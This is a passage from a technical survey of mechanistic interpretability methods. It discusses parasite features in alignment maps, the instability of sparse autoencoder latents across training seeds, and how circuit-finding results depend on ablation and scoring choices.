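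This reply seems right about mixed directions in general, especially because how we divide a direction into used and ignored parts depends on which directions we treat as perpendicular. A better test is whether anything the later layers respond to differs between singular and plural subjects in ordinary runs. In the example nothing does, whatever coordinates we use, because those layers respond only to *s*, and *s* is 0 for both.

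### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a more general problem that doesn't require a dormant direction. They imagine an English language model with one extra neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it doesn't affect the model's output. An ordinary direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. An alignment map can link the two, so that swapping in "the woman" makes the model continue "The man next to the counter" with "are". By the standard of interchange interventions, the model appears to make its verbs agree with gender. They call such a link a *parasite feature*.

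The mechanism is easiest to see in the formula for a swap. If the alignment map is linear and we swap one of its variables, the base activation *h*_b becomes

*h*_b + (*r* · (*h*_s − *h*_b)) *w*,

where *h*_s is the source activation, *r* is the direction along which the map reads the difference between the two inputs, and *w* is the direction in which it moves the base. A rotation forces *r* and *w* to be the same. A general linear map requires only that *r · w* = 1, so it can read gender and write verb number.

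Suppose the first entry of an activation is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and the model writes a plural verb when the second entry is positive. All the subjects are singular, so "man" is (−1, −1) and "woman" is (1, −1). If a swap reads along *r* = (1, 0) and writes along *w* = (1, 1), swapping "woman" into "man" gives (1, 1), and the verb becomes plural. A rotation that reads and writes along the diagonal gives (0, 0), which is on the boundary between singular and plural. If the gender values were −3 and 3 instead, the same rotation would give (0, 2) and also make the verb plural.

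The paper proves both results in general form. A linear map can create a parasite feature if the spread of each class's inputs along the direction the map reads is small enough relative to the required distance between those inputs and the boundary where the output changes. Rotations can also create one, but the two classes have to be much further apart.

These features also appear in real models. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, Sutter, Yao and colleagues used a rotation followed by a general linear map on two of the coordinates. Adding the linear map let them control the verb's number through the subject's gender more strongly than rotation alone, in sentences held back from training. This example is unlikely to mislead anyone, since the model still writes "is" after "the woman" without the intervention.

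The other main example is more worrying because it looks plausible. Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, adds two-digit numbers with about 99% accuracy. To add 27 and 64, a person would carry a one from the units to the tens, and a 2025 benchmark for interpretability methods proposed that the model might do the same. If so, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change the model's answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the extended maps succeeded.

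Several further tests suggest that this carry variable is parasitic. Removing the two dimensions that the map used lowered addition accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The same kind of map could also make the carry worth any number from 1 to 9 instead of ten, with at least 96.6% success for each, although it is hard to imagine a method of addition that uses a carry worth seven. The geometry was also suspicious, because the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output, whereas the two lined up for genuine subject-verb agreement.

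The model could still have a carry variable that it stores non-linearly. The ablation is weaker evidence against one than it looks, because language models can sometimes make up for a missing component, and the small drop was slightly larger than the drop from ablating random dimensions. But the high intervention accuracy clearly wasn't good evidence for the variable, even though the maps were linear and only a little more flexible than rotations.

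### Preferring simple maps

Another option is to allow any map but give more credit to simple ones. Researchers debated this for probes some years earlier, because a complex enough probe can memorise a property the network never uses. Some proposed testing how much a probe could memorise, some proposed reporting its accuracy at each level of complexity, and others proposed counting the bits needed to describe both the probe and its mistakes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues say that researchers never settled the debate.

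Whether an alignment map counts as simple also depends on which operations we take as basic, just as the two causal models of the two-pair task each made their own interventions look simple. A preference for simple maps would have led us to accept the parasitic carry variable, because it needed only a rotation and a linear adjustment to two coordinates.

Comparisons are more reliable. Matching the algorithm to the 410-million-parameter Pythia model took a complicated map before training and a much simpler one afterwards. The maps came from the same set each time, so the difference must come from the network. We can therefore say that training reduced the complexity of the map this algorithm needs. This is a structural claim that could have been false, and it doesn't depend on where we draw the line between simple and complicated.

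### Testing on new inputs

We could require a map to work on inputs that weren't used to find it, which a lookup table for 16 inputs can't do because it has no entry for a seventeenth. Geiger, Harding and Icard think that questions about triviality are best approached through generalisation and prediction. If an algorithm really describes how a system works, it should help us predict what the system will do next.

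How well a non-linear map performs depends heavily on how new the test inputs are. In the Pythia experiments, the non-linear maps did well on held-out sentences that used the same names as the training sentences. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names in the test sentences, IIA was low. The maps had apparently learned something about particular names rather than a general way to find who was giving and who was receiving.

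However, parasite features can pass a similar test. Sutter, Yao and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and asked for the overall sentiment. The adjectives should determine the answer, but the researchers trained a map to make the model's verdict depend on whether the noun belonged to entertainment or food. The training nouns included "movie" and "dinner", and the test nouns included "concert" and "breakfast". No nouns or adjectives appeared in both sets. On the new words, swaps between the two categories still made the intended verdict about 37 times more probable relative to the other one.

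This generalisation is less surprising than it sounds, because the model has one direction that separates food from entertainment and another that pushes it towards "positive" or "negative", and both work for unfamiliar words. Generalisation is evidence that both directions are real, but not necessarily that the model connects them. We still need to know whether information normally passes from one to the other.

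### Controls with random weights and wrong algorithms

Any method for finding structure in a trained network can also be run on one with random weights. If it finds the same structure in both, the result can't be evidence of anything the network learned. In the Pythia models, the non-linear alignment maps clearly fail this control and the linear maps do much better, although earlier studies sometimes found above-chance scores for linear maps on random networks. Researchers have also used the control on sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

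We can't measure how much structure a trained network has by subtracting the random network's score from its score. The two smallest Pythia models scored lower after full training than with random weights. Sutter, Minder and colleagues suggest that these models' activations become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes it harder for a map to extract the information it needs. A random network may also preserve its inputs very well, so it isn't an example of a system with no structure.

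Random weights are probably a poor control for parasite features. A parasite relies on directions that the model learned in training, such as one that controls whether a verb is singular or plural, and a random network may have no comparable directions. Keeping the trained network and changing the algorithm is a more useful control. If the same class of maps fits an algorithm with a carry worth seven as easily as one with a carry worth ten, the fit with ten is little evidence that the network uses that algorithm.

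### Learned blocks

Non-linear maps may cause trouble because of what they mix together, not because they are non-linear. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) give a result that supports this in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*. They start with a representation whose coordinates are grouped into *blocks*, one for each concept. For example, an SAE may spread a concept over several latents, which then make up one block. Under certain assumptions, some methods can identify the blocks but not the coordinates inside them. Two training runs could therefore place a concept in the same block but represent it with different coordinates inside that block.

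Zaghw and colleagues ask which changes of representation always preserve the causal meaning of the blocks. They allow any reversible change within a block, linear or not, and any reordering of the coordinates, as long as we track which coordinates belong to which concept. They prove that these changes preserve every constructive abstraction built on the blocks, and that any other change breaks at least one abstraction.

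When a change of coordinates mixes blocks, setting one concept to a constant can depend on the value of another. Suppose we have two binary variables, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each its own block, and we replace them with *y*₁, which is 1 if *x*₁ and *x*₂ differ and 0 otherwise, and *y*₂ = *x*₂. We can still recover both original variables, but we need both new coordinates to work out *x*₁. To set *x*₁ to 0, we have to copy the current value of *y*₂ into *y*₁. This change of coordinates is almost the same as the one between the two causal models of the two-pair task.

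A transformation that mixes blocks can still preserve an abstraction. Suppose four binary variables form two blocks, (*x*₁, *x*₂) and (*x*₃, *x*₄), and the concept for each block is whether its two values differ. Flipping both *x*₁ and *x*₂ whenever *x*₃ is 1 mixes the blocks, but it never changes whether *x*₁ and *x*₂ differ, so the abstraction survives. The theorem describes the transformations that preserve *every* abstraction on the blocks, and a particular abstraction can survive others too.

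In a small synthetic experiment, Zaghw and colleagues trained separate autoencoders and translated interventions on blocks from one to another, with approximately the same effects. An intervention on a whole block can thus mean the same thing in different representations even when its individual coordinates don't. This supports intervening on a concept without deciding which coordinates are real. But the result assumes that the blocks and their concepts are given. If we could draw the blocks after applying any map we liked, we could construct the lookup table again, with *E*₁ as one of the blocks.

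### Which restrictions assume something about storage

Some of these restrictions concern only what depends on what, while others also require an assumption about how a network encodes information.

| Restriction | Assumption about storage |
|---|---|
| The map must work on new inputs | None, though someone has to choose the inputs |
| The map must do better than on random weights, or than with absurd algorithms | None |
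| The proposed variable must matter in ordinary runs | None |
| The map must be linear | The network stores each variable in a linear subspace |
| The map must be simple | The network stores variables in a form that is simple by the chosen measure |
| The map must respect given blocks | The network stores each concept in its own group of coordinates |

The restrictions that assume nothing about storage can expose a bad map, but nobody has shown that together they leave only one algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention that one could instead start from an independent account of what a network's internal states represent and rule out algorithms that conflict with it. That might well narrow the choice, but it requires first settling what particular states represent, which a purely structural claim was supposed to leave open.

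A researcher can avoid some of these assumptions by stating the restriction in the claim. An example with invented numbers is "Some rotation of this layer, with two dimensions for the variable, gives 95% IIA on these inputs and 55% in a random network." This claim is true or false whether or not the network generally stores variables linearly. It is a claim about structure, and the lookup table can't make it true. The researcher needs an assumption about how the network stores its variables only to conclude that "the network uses this algorithm", and parasite features show that this inference can fail even when the first claim is true.

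## Sparse autoencoder features: unstable units, reproducible subspaces

Many of the named features that researchers report in language models are latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE retrained from different starting weights often finds different latents, which suggests that they are not the model's own units. But many of the latents that fail to recur lie in a region of activation space that recurs across training runs. This makes SAEs a good test of the difference between object claims and structural claims.

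### What the training rewards

Training an SAE minimises reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of its latents. The popular TopK variant keeps only the *k* largest strengths for each input, which makes the penalty unnecessary. We write *d*ᵢ for the direction of latent *i*.

Neither the reconstruction error nor the penalty depends on what the later layers do with the activation. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with coloured shapes in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes as six perpendicular directions of length 1, and represents a blue square by adding "blue" to "square". An SAE with six latents can reconstruct this exactly using two latents, each at strength 1. An SAE with nine latents, one for each combination, can do the same using one latent at strength √2. The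 sum of the strengths falls from 2 to about 1.41, so the nine-latent SAE has the lower penalty even if the later layers only use colour and shape separately.

Even at a fixed size, several dictionaries can be equally good. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs on points from a circle. If the points lie evenly around the circle, rotating all the latents by the same angle leaves the average loss unchanged, so the final angle depends on the starting weights. Real activations are less symmetrical, but the loss still has many local minima, where no small change to the weights lowers it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, attribute the differences they found between SAEs to these minima.

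### Other seeds and other sizes

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. Since latents have no fixed order, the researchers paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder's vectors and once with the decoder's, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared, and 30% were shared between SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

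The share of latents without a counterpart fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these latents had accurate descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model using its description to predict where it would be active scored 0.865 out of 1. The latent paired with it in a second SAE had a cosine similarity of just 0.10 to it.

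Changing the size of the dictionary also changes the latents. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Latents that improved the reconstruction added information the smaller SAE had been missing, while those that made it worse duplicated information already carried by a similar latent. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close match in the SAE with 768, including one for "make sure".

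Other latents split as dictionaries grow. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that a single latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, became three in a larger SAE, one of them for digits. Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a first, treating each direction as an activation. The second SAE broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German things and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

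However, the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and they come from another SAE that favours sparse descriptions, so it is hard to see why they should count as atoms if the original latents don't. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a canonical set of units exists and recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

### Good descriptions of random networks

Perhaps the best latents are the ones that people can describe. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model wrote a description based on texts that activated the latent. Using only that description, it then judged whether the words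 marked in new texts were the ones that activated the latent.

In many settings, particularly with the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. They scored near chance only in a control where each word got a new random vector every time it occurred. This is probably because random layers still give different words different activations, so an SAE can find latents for particular words even if the network has learned nothing. But latents from later layers were active on a wider range of words in trained models, while in random networks most were active on only one word or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that a high average score is not evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. They don't conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

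An SAE whose directions are kept close to their random starting values can still score nearly as well as fully trained SAEs on several standard tests, according to a 2026 result by Korznikov and colleagues that Shi and colleagues cite in their survey of superposition.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) proposes a statistical test instead. Each latent gets a "knockoff", an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other latents but adds no information about the label a classifier has to predict. The classifier receives both, and a latent passes if the classifier relies on it sufficiently more than on its knockoff. Enkhbayar tested 512 highly active latents from Pythia 70M, using a classifier that predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative. With the threshold set so that no more than 10% of the passes should be false, 129 latents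 passed.

"Real" here means informative about the sentiment of film reviews. A latent for French verbs would fail the test, and a latent for the word "awful" might well pass it in a random network. Enkhbayar describes the other 75% of the latents as noise or spurious correlations, but the test can't establish that. The 10% guarantee also depends on treating the strengths as roughly Gaussian, although many are often exactly zero.

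### Ninety-six autoencoders

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each latent reappears across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, again varying only the starting weights. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active at a time. They took one SAE as the anchor and calculated a reappearance rate for each of its latents, which is the fraction of the other 95 SAEs that contain a direction with a cosine of 0.7 or more to that latent.

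The mean rate was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent *stable* if its rate is at least 0.95 and *unstable* if it is at most 0.05. In their comparison of SAE types, 52.2% of the latents in this setting were stable and 9.8% were unstable. In their comparison of models, they report 44.7% and 8.0% for what appears to be the same setting, so it is safer to say that about half the latents were stable and about a tenth were unstable.

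The reconstruction depended mostly on the stable latents. An average stable latent was active on 0.44% of tokens and an average unstable one on 0.18%, so the researchers switched off four unstable latents for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Switching off the unstable latents still did little harm to the reconstruction, or to GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the real activation. Switching off a quarter as many stable latents did much more damage.

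The descriptions of unstable and stable latents also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the unstable group and 32.0% of the stable group. A typical unstable latent responded to words beginning with "wr", and a typical stable one responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose.

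When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although the features' descriptions could still score well. The share of features that reappear can therefore distinguish a trained network from a random one where the quality of the descriptions does not.

### Recovering a region without its members

The unstable latents still had structure as a group. Gerasimov and colleagues estimated the *effective rank* of the stable and unstable groups, roughly the number of dimensions over which each group's directions spread. Of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the stable latents spread over about 620 and the unstable ones over 450 to 500, depending on the cutoff. The main dimensions of the unstable group in one SAE also accounted well for the unstable group in another, even though the individual latents didn't match.

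A random 500-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space would contain about 65% of the squared length of an arbitrary direction, so some overlap between SAEs is inevitable. Gerasimov and colleagues provide better evidence that the unstable directions have something in common across training runs. They trained a classifier to pick out these directions in one SAE, and it did nearly as well on a different SAE.

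To see how a shared region could produce unstable latents, the researchers made artificial data from known directions. They chose 100 directions in a 32-dimensional space, confined 20 of them to a single plane, and made each artificial activation the sum of eight of the 100. They then trained TopK SAEs on this data from several seeds. The latents for the 80 unconfined directions recurred almost every time and closely matched the true directions. The latents for the 20 in the plane recurred only about 25% of the time and matched poorly, but the subspaces those latents spanned were more alike across seeds than chance would predict.

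*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) explains the contrast with a theorem adapted from earlier work on sparse dictionaries. The theorem assumes that no two different combinations of up to *k* latents add up to the same activation. If two dictionaries meet this condition and both exactly rebuild a rich enough set of activations using *k* latents per activation, they must be identical except for the order and scale of their latents. Twenty directions in a plane break the condition, because a direction that lies between two others is a weighted sum of them, so an SAE can use those two in its place.

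The theorem gives little assurance about real SAEs. The number of activations it calls for is *k* times the square of the number of ways to choose *k* latents, which is more than 10³⁶⁰ for the GPT-2 SAEs. It also assumes exact reconstruction, while those SAEs leave about 11% of the variance unexplained. But the theorem's conditions are only sufficient, and most of the latents in the artificial data were recoverable from far fewer examples.

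The SAEs recovered the plane only approximately. The cosine threshold of 0.7 for a match corresponds to an angle of about 46°, so if each SAE had just four latents evenly spaced around the plane, any latent lying in it would have recurred. Only about 25% did, so many latents must have pointed partly out of the plane or bunched together within it.

Still, the experiment shows that a claim about a subspace can be sound even when claims about the individual latents in it are not. "This SAE has found the network's feature *d*₁₇" would fail for most of the latents in the plane, because another seed would give a different *d*₁₇, but "These inputs differ from one another within this plane" would hold, at least roughly, whichever SAE was used. Similarly, the invented model can be described as having one plural feature or two, and both accounts agree on the plane that contains *u*₁ and *u*₂. Removing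 the whole plane is also a better way to remove the information than removing a single latent, because the other latents may still carry some of it.

Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this mechanism may not explain every unstable latent in a real model. The structural claim about the unstable latents' region is better supported than any object claim about the latents themselves, but that part of the activation seems to matter little, since the unstable latents had little effect on GPT-2's predictions.

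### Whether stable latents are objects after all

About half of the latents in GPT-2 recur, and these matter most. Someone could reasonably see the stable latents as discoveries and the unstable ones as failures of an imperfect method.

The stability might not be real if latents passed the 0.7 test merely because they had many neighbours. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) studied this in SAEs trained on Pythia 70M in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They defined *neighbour crowding* as a latent's average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. They had expected isolated latents to recur more, because every SAE would have to learn them, whereas different SAEs could learn different latents in a crowded region.

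If we pick a stable and an unstable latent at random, we can tell which is which from crowding alone about 82% of the time. Adding five other statistics from the same SAE raises this to 87%, while using only how often each latent activates gives 61%.

But crowding didn't produce false matches. Lim and colleagues compared how strongly each stable latent and its partner in another SAE activated on the same text. The median correlation was 0.90 for partners and at most 0.03 for second-closest candidates. Each stable latent thus had a specific counterpart that responded to the same words, not just any direction from a shared region. The researchers did not test whether the two latents play the same causal role.

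This makes it hard to dismiss stable latents as accidents of the starting weights. It doesn't establish that they are the network's units, because the SAEs in these comparisons were the same size and were trained with the same objective on the same data in the same order. In the example of the coloured shapes, SAEs with six latents could all find the three colours and three shapes, and SAEs with nine could all find the nine combinations. Both sets would be perfectly stable, but they can't both be the network's basic units. Retraining with new seeds can show that a latent depends on the starting weights, but not that it depends on the objective's preference for sparse descriptions.

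The case that a latent is a real object would be stronger if the latent recurred in dictionaries of different sizes and types, and if interventions showed that later layers use it separately from its neighbours. Until then, it is safer to claim that activations at this layer vary in a way that SAEs of a given kind reliably assign to one latent. This claim is about how the activations relate to a method, and it can be false, as the random GPT-2 shows.

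### Features that form curves and surfaces

Some features, such as the circle of weekdays, may not be directions. Michaud and colleagues use the term *feature manifold* for features whose values form a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional shape. When they trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on a circle, each latent covered an arc of it, and adding latents kept lowering the loss slightly.

The 24 latents divide up one circle, and none of them is the feature by itself. A researcher who counted latents would report 24 objects instead of one, and would probably find a good description for each, such as "late morning" if the circle represented the time of day. The structural description is that the activations lie on a closed loop and that certain inputs are neighbours on it. That doesn't depend on how the latents divide the circle, and it is a substantive claim because the activations might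 have lain along a line.

Tiles can pass the test for stability. With 24 evenly spaced latents, every direction in the plane is within 7.5° of one of them, so the latents of any two such SAEs would match with cosines above 0.99 however the tiles were rotated. The latents would also be crowded, but Lim and colleagues' results suggest that tiling isn't the usual explanation for crowded, stable latents. If the tiles fell in different places in two SAEs, a latent in one would often share its words with two neighbouring tiles in the other, but the second-closest candidates in their study shared almost none.

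Tiling could also use up most of a dictionary's latents. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, one common manifold took so many that an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features. But when they trained SAEs on points whose distance from the centre varied, extra latents soon stopped helping and tiling didn't occur. They don't know which case is closer to real networks.

### Thresholds and types of autoencoder

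The share of stable latents also depends heavily on the type of SAE. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent, and HierarchicalTopK SAEs are trained to work at several values of *k* at once. These are some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results for SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2.

| Type of SAE | Latents active at a time | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
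| ReLU with a penalty on strengths | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The ReLU SAE has about 50 unstable latents, while the TopK SAE with a similar number of active latents has about 1,600. This is a problem for the structural claim too, because a ReLU SAE has hardly any unstable region to reproduce. The ReLU SAE also explains less of the variance, so one guess is that it leaves out the part of the activation that TopK SAEs divide up in different ways.

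The 0.7 threshold is not entirely arbitrary, because unrelated directions in hundreds of dimensions almost never have a cosine that high, even though two directions that do share only half of their squared length. When Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one of two SAEs, no latent passed the threshold. Raising it lowers the share of latents counted as stable for every type of SAE, but the ranking of the types stays the same.

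Other choices affect stability more. In GPT-2, the share of unstable latents fell from 21.9% at layer 4 to 3.1% at layer 10. In layer 7 of Pythia 160M, it rose from 6.2% to 46.8% when the dictionary grew from 16,384 latents to 65,536. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of latents were stable when at most 64 could be active at a time, compared with 3.4% when the limit was 256. Longer training reduces the unstable share, but in the main GPT-2 setting the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. A summary such as "half of GPT-2's features are stable" is therefore misleading unless it also gives the layer, type of SAE, dictionary size and threshold.

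### Consistency as a goal of training

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should treat consistency across training runs as a standard requirement for SAEs, because without it they can't replicate one another's findings and have to relabel thousands of latents after every run. They propose measuring consistency by pairing the latents of two SAEs and averaging the absolute cosine similarities of the pairs. TopK SAEs trained on a language model's activations reached about 0.80 on this measure.

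That is an average similarity, not the share of latents that match, so many latents could still fail to recur. Song and colleagues also found that TopK SAEs recovered the true directions in artificial data much better than standard SAEs did (scores of 0.97 and 0.63). The ranking for stability in GPT-2 was the reverse. The TopK SAEs had the correct dictionary size and *k* for the artificial data, but nobody knows the correct values for GPT-2, or whether there are any.

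SAE latents can be chosen for consistency with little loss in reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. During that training, though, some latents drifted towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions are useful for reconstruction.

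However, reusing the same seed is the easiest way to get consistency that has nothing to do with the network. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the SAEs in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, and they suspect this helps explain why another group could match latents between neighbouring layers.

Consistent latents are useful to anyone who wants to reuse labels. For structural claims, it would make more sense to measure whether the *subspaces* are consistent, which an average over pairs of latents can miss. For example, if two SAEs each span the same plane with two perpendicular latents, but one pair is rotated 45° from the other, they would score only 0.71 even though the subspace is identical.

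## Many circuits for one behaviour

Repeating a search for a circuit can produce a different circuit, just as retraining a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can produce different latents. There is often less reason to doubt that a circuit's parts are real than that latents are, because many circuits consist of components that the network's designers put there. But several different sets of these components can pass the same tests, so it isn't obvious what we learn about the network by finding one such set.

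### How researchers find and score a circuit

The components of a transformer circuit are usually attention heads and MLP blocks, the layers of ordinary neurons that alternate with attention. Later components can read whatever earlier ones have added to the main list of activations, so researchers draw a graph with an edge from each component to every later one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five language models whose graphs have between 1,324 and 80,581 edges.

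A widely used search method called ACDC starts with the whole graph and a set of paired inputs. One input in each pair is ordinary, and the other is a corrupted version that lacks the information the task depends on. ACDC goes through the edges one at a time and replaces the value passing along each edge with the value from the corrupted input. It deletes the edge if

KL(*p* ‖ *p*′) < τ.

Here *p* is the full model's probabilities for the next word, and *p*′ is its probabilities when this edge and all those already deleted carry corrupted values. KL measures how far *p*′ departs from *p*, and τ is a threshold the researchers choose. The edges that remain are the circuit. If two edges do the same job, ACDC can delete the one it tests first, but it must then keep the other. Testing them in the opposite order would give a different circuit.

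A circuit is *sufficient* if the behaviour survives when researchers replace everything outside the circuit, and *necessary* if the behaviour disappears when they replace the circuit itself. Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely sparse, sufficient and necessary all at once, and that they typically explain 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour.

The most studied example is the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 for indirect object identification (IOI), the naming task from the experiments on alignment maps. The model gives each possible next word a score, called a logit. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John" measures how strongly the model prefers the right name. Wang and colleagues scored their circuit by this gap, which was 87% of the full model's.

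### What replaces the removed parts

Testing a circuit requires replacing the outputs of the components outside it. Zero ablation sets these outputs to zero, mean ablation uses their average over some set of inputs, and resample ablation uses their values on a different input. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that these methods delete different information. Zero ablation deletes everything a component contributes, while the other two delete only what varies between the inputs. For example, the next word in the IOI sentences is always a name. Mean ablation preserves that information, so the circuit only has to determine which name comes next, whereas under zero ablation it must also determine that the next word is a name.

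Miller and colleagues demonstrate this on a tiny transformer that was compiled from a program rather than trained, so its algorithm is known. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One edge supplies an attention head with the positions of the characters. These are the same for every input, so resampling the edge changes nothing, but zeroing it breaks the program. Earlier researchers had counted this edge as part of the correct circuit and penalised three search methods for missing it. All three methods used or approximated resampling. When Miller and colleagues instead scored the methods against the edges that matter under resampling, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

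The difference also matters in trained models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tests a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on questions about capital cities, such as choosing between Paris and Stockholm. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons also mattered for rephrased questions and for new ones. But giving them their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because those values hardly differ from question to question. The model's preference depends on these neurons being on, but there is no sign that they carry information about particular capitals, as the name "circuit for capitals" would suggest.

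The IOI circuit's score also depends on smaller decisions. Miller and colleagues found that replacing edges instead of whole components raised it, in one version to a median well above 100%, and that resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation. The score also changes depending on whether results are averaged across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's result by the full model's. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 on one prompt and by 0.5 on another, and the circuit does so by 3 and by 1. Averaging before dividing gives 4 / 4.5, or 89%, but dividing before averaging gives 138%.

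Makou and colleagues note that many studies keep everything a component sends out if even one of its edges belongs to the circuit. This choice can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the edges the search selected.

This doesn't make circuits meaningless, but it does make "this is the circuit for IOI" an incomplete claim. A structural claim that another researcher could check would be "these edges carry enough of the difference between these two kinds of sentence to recover 87% of the preference."

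### Every circuit in a small network

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, so in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

Méloux and colleagues tried both strategies that researchers use on larger models. In "where-then-what", researchers locate a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit as a separate network, which amounts to zero ablation of everything else, and found 85 that computed XOR without error. They then looked for consistent ways to label the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as "and" or "or". There were an average of 535.8 sets of labels per circuit, for a total of 45,543 explanations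 of one tiny network.

The other strategy, "what-then-where", starts from an algorithm, and distributed alignment search (DAS) uses it. One way to compute XOR is "*A* or *B*, but not both", and another is "*A* without *B*, or *B* without *A*". Méloux and colleagues counted 56 such formulas that a network of this depth could implement. They tried to match the intermediate steps of two algorithms to every possible group of neurons in the example network. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), including some for each algorithm.

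As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. The circuit counts are underestimates, because the search skipped circuits that left out less than about 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

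Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer to compute up to six logic gates at once, expecting the extra tasks to make the networks use their neurons more efficiently. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, but there was no clear change beyond that. Language models are much larger than these networks and also have far more tasks to learn, so it is hard to say whether they would have more explanations or fewer.

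They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuits or at least 3,209.

The totals count two circuits separately even if they differ by a single dispensable connection, so they are less alarming than they look. Many of the labels may also be closely related. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when only *B* is 1, 0.5 when only *A* is 1, and 1 when both are. If we count anything above 0.2 as "on", the neuron computes "or". With a cutoff of 0.45 it copies *A*, and with a cutoff of 0.8 it computes "and". These are different gates, but the order of the four activations is a structural fact about the neuron that stays the same whichever label we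 choose.

### What the surviving circuits share

Makou and colleagues looked for such common ground in language models. Each prompt contained five words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the original five again, and the correct output was the sixth word. The researchers varied only the words' frequency in the training data. They ran ACDC three times in each of five conditions on each of five Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

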